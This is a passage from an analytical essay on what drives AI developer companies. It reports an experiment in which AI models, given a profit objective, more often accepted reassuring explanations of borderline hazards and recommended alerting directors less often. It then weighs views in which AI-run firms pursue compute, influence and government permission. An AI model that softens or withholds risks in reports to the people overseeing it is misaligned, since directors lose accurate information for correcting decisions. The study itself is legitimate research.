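- A cleaner's score for eye irritation fell right on the line between two warning categories, and the expert preferred the milder one.

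Eight AI models were tested with three versions of the instructions. The first gave no objective. The second asked the models to maximise profitability and reminded them that needless alarms and missed risks were both errors. The third added what each kind of error would cost. Each combination of model, document and instruction was run 50 times, for 3,600 trials in all. Three AI models, one of which was also among the eight tested, judged the reports.

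| Instruction | Reports that recommended telling the board | Change in reports that accepted the reassuring explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No objective | 74.4% | |
| Maximise profit | 60.5% | +6.8 percentage points |
| Maximise profit, with the costs of both errors | 66.0% | +5.4 percentage points |

In more than 99 percent of trials, the models acknowledged the danger in their written reasoning. But with the profit instruction, they used financial arguments to dismiss the risk in 36 percent of trials, up from 24 percent, and argued less often that an investigation would save money in the long run. They also rated the same problem as less severe. Nobody had told the models to hide problems, but directors who relied on these reports would have heard about fewer of them.

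The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted the reassuring explanation about 21 points more often under the profit instruction, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen hardly changed. So the way a developer trains its model can affect how another company pursues profit, which gives developers a kind of influence over their customers that doesn't appear in lobbying budgets. In a small follow-up test, letting o4-mini reason for longer cut the effect from about 20 points to 3.

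It is less clear that profit is the cause. In a further test with four models, So tried other objectives and removed the reminder about errors. Acceptance rose by 9.7 points when the objective was to maximise growth, 8.3 when it was profit, 7.2 when it was "sound business judgment" and 6.4 when it was to serve all stakeholders, though the last increase narrowly missed statistical significance. An objective of safety alone made almost no difference. So's conclusion is that the direction of the objective matters, but if models simply followed that direction, the safety objective should have made them more cautious. Perhaps almost any business objective makes models treat a borderline problem as routine.

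The documents were deliberately ambiguous, and the models always flagged obvious dangers. In each trial, the model saw a single document and had no colleagues to ask and no chance to reconsider. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Even so, the experiment identifies a way for a firm's effective goal to drift from what its directors intend. Kerr's insurance clerks adjusted to a badly designed pay scheme because they wanted the money, but one sentence about profit changed what most of the models reported even though they had nothing to gain.

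### If the firm needs fewer workers and less outside money

If a developer's models come to do most of its work and its profits pay for all the compute it can get, lenders and employees will lose much of their influence over it, as predicted in work on gradual disempowerment. In the compute example, the firm with *V* = 40 raises its research from 44 units to 80 once the lenders' requirement disappears, while the firm with *V* = 10 stays at 20. Without pressure from outsiders, a firm's choices would therefore reveal what it values, though the three views disagree about where those values come from.

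On the structural view, if models could do the staff's jobs, a developer's aims would come from the structures that remained: the owners' votes, the law, competitors, chip suppliers and the state. Some legal arrangements would become stronger. OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, but that threat would then be weak, so a foundation or trust might be able to enforce an unpopular decision. A company answerable to ordinary shareholders would still seek profit, and would enter its customers' industries wherever Teece's reasoning implied that doing so would pay. If this view is right, developers will come to differ according to who owns and controls them, and a new chief executive will change little.

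The leadership view implies instead that companies will differ because their founders and executives do. The few people with control could keep a model for science, sell it cheaply, offer it to a favoured government or switch it off. Two developers with similar owners and equally large reserves might make opposite choices, and each might reverse course when its leader left. Leaders would still face limits, since So's experiments suggest that a workforce of AI models may not carry out instructions as intended.

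If the convergence view is right, greater freedom will make less difference than the other two views suggest. The developer would keep acquiring compute and influence even after it stopped relying on lenders, because these help with whatever it wants to do next. It might care less about money and more about electricity, chips and the government's permission, which it could not produce for itself. It could then sell less to the public and lobby more.

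*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) extends this reasoning to companies that people own but AI systems run. It argues that these systems will need money, energy and above all compute, whatever their goals. Companies whose AI managers hand control to systems with different goals will waste their resources and fail, so those that pursue a consistent aim will survive. This selection argument is looser than Friedman's because the aim need not be profit. It also assumes that competition is strong enough to drive out wasteful companies, but a developer far ahead of its rivals might not face such competition.

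If a developer chose not to buy compute it could afford, that would be evidence against the convergence view, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was close to doing so in 2026. OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year.
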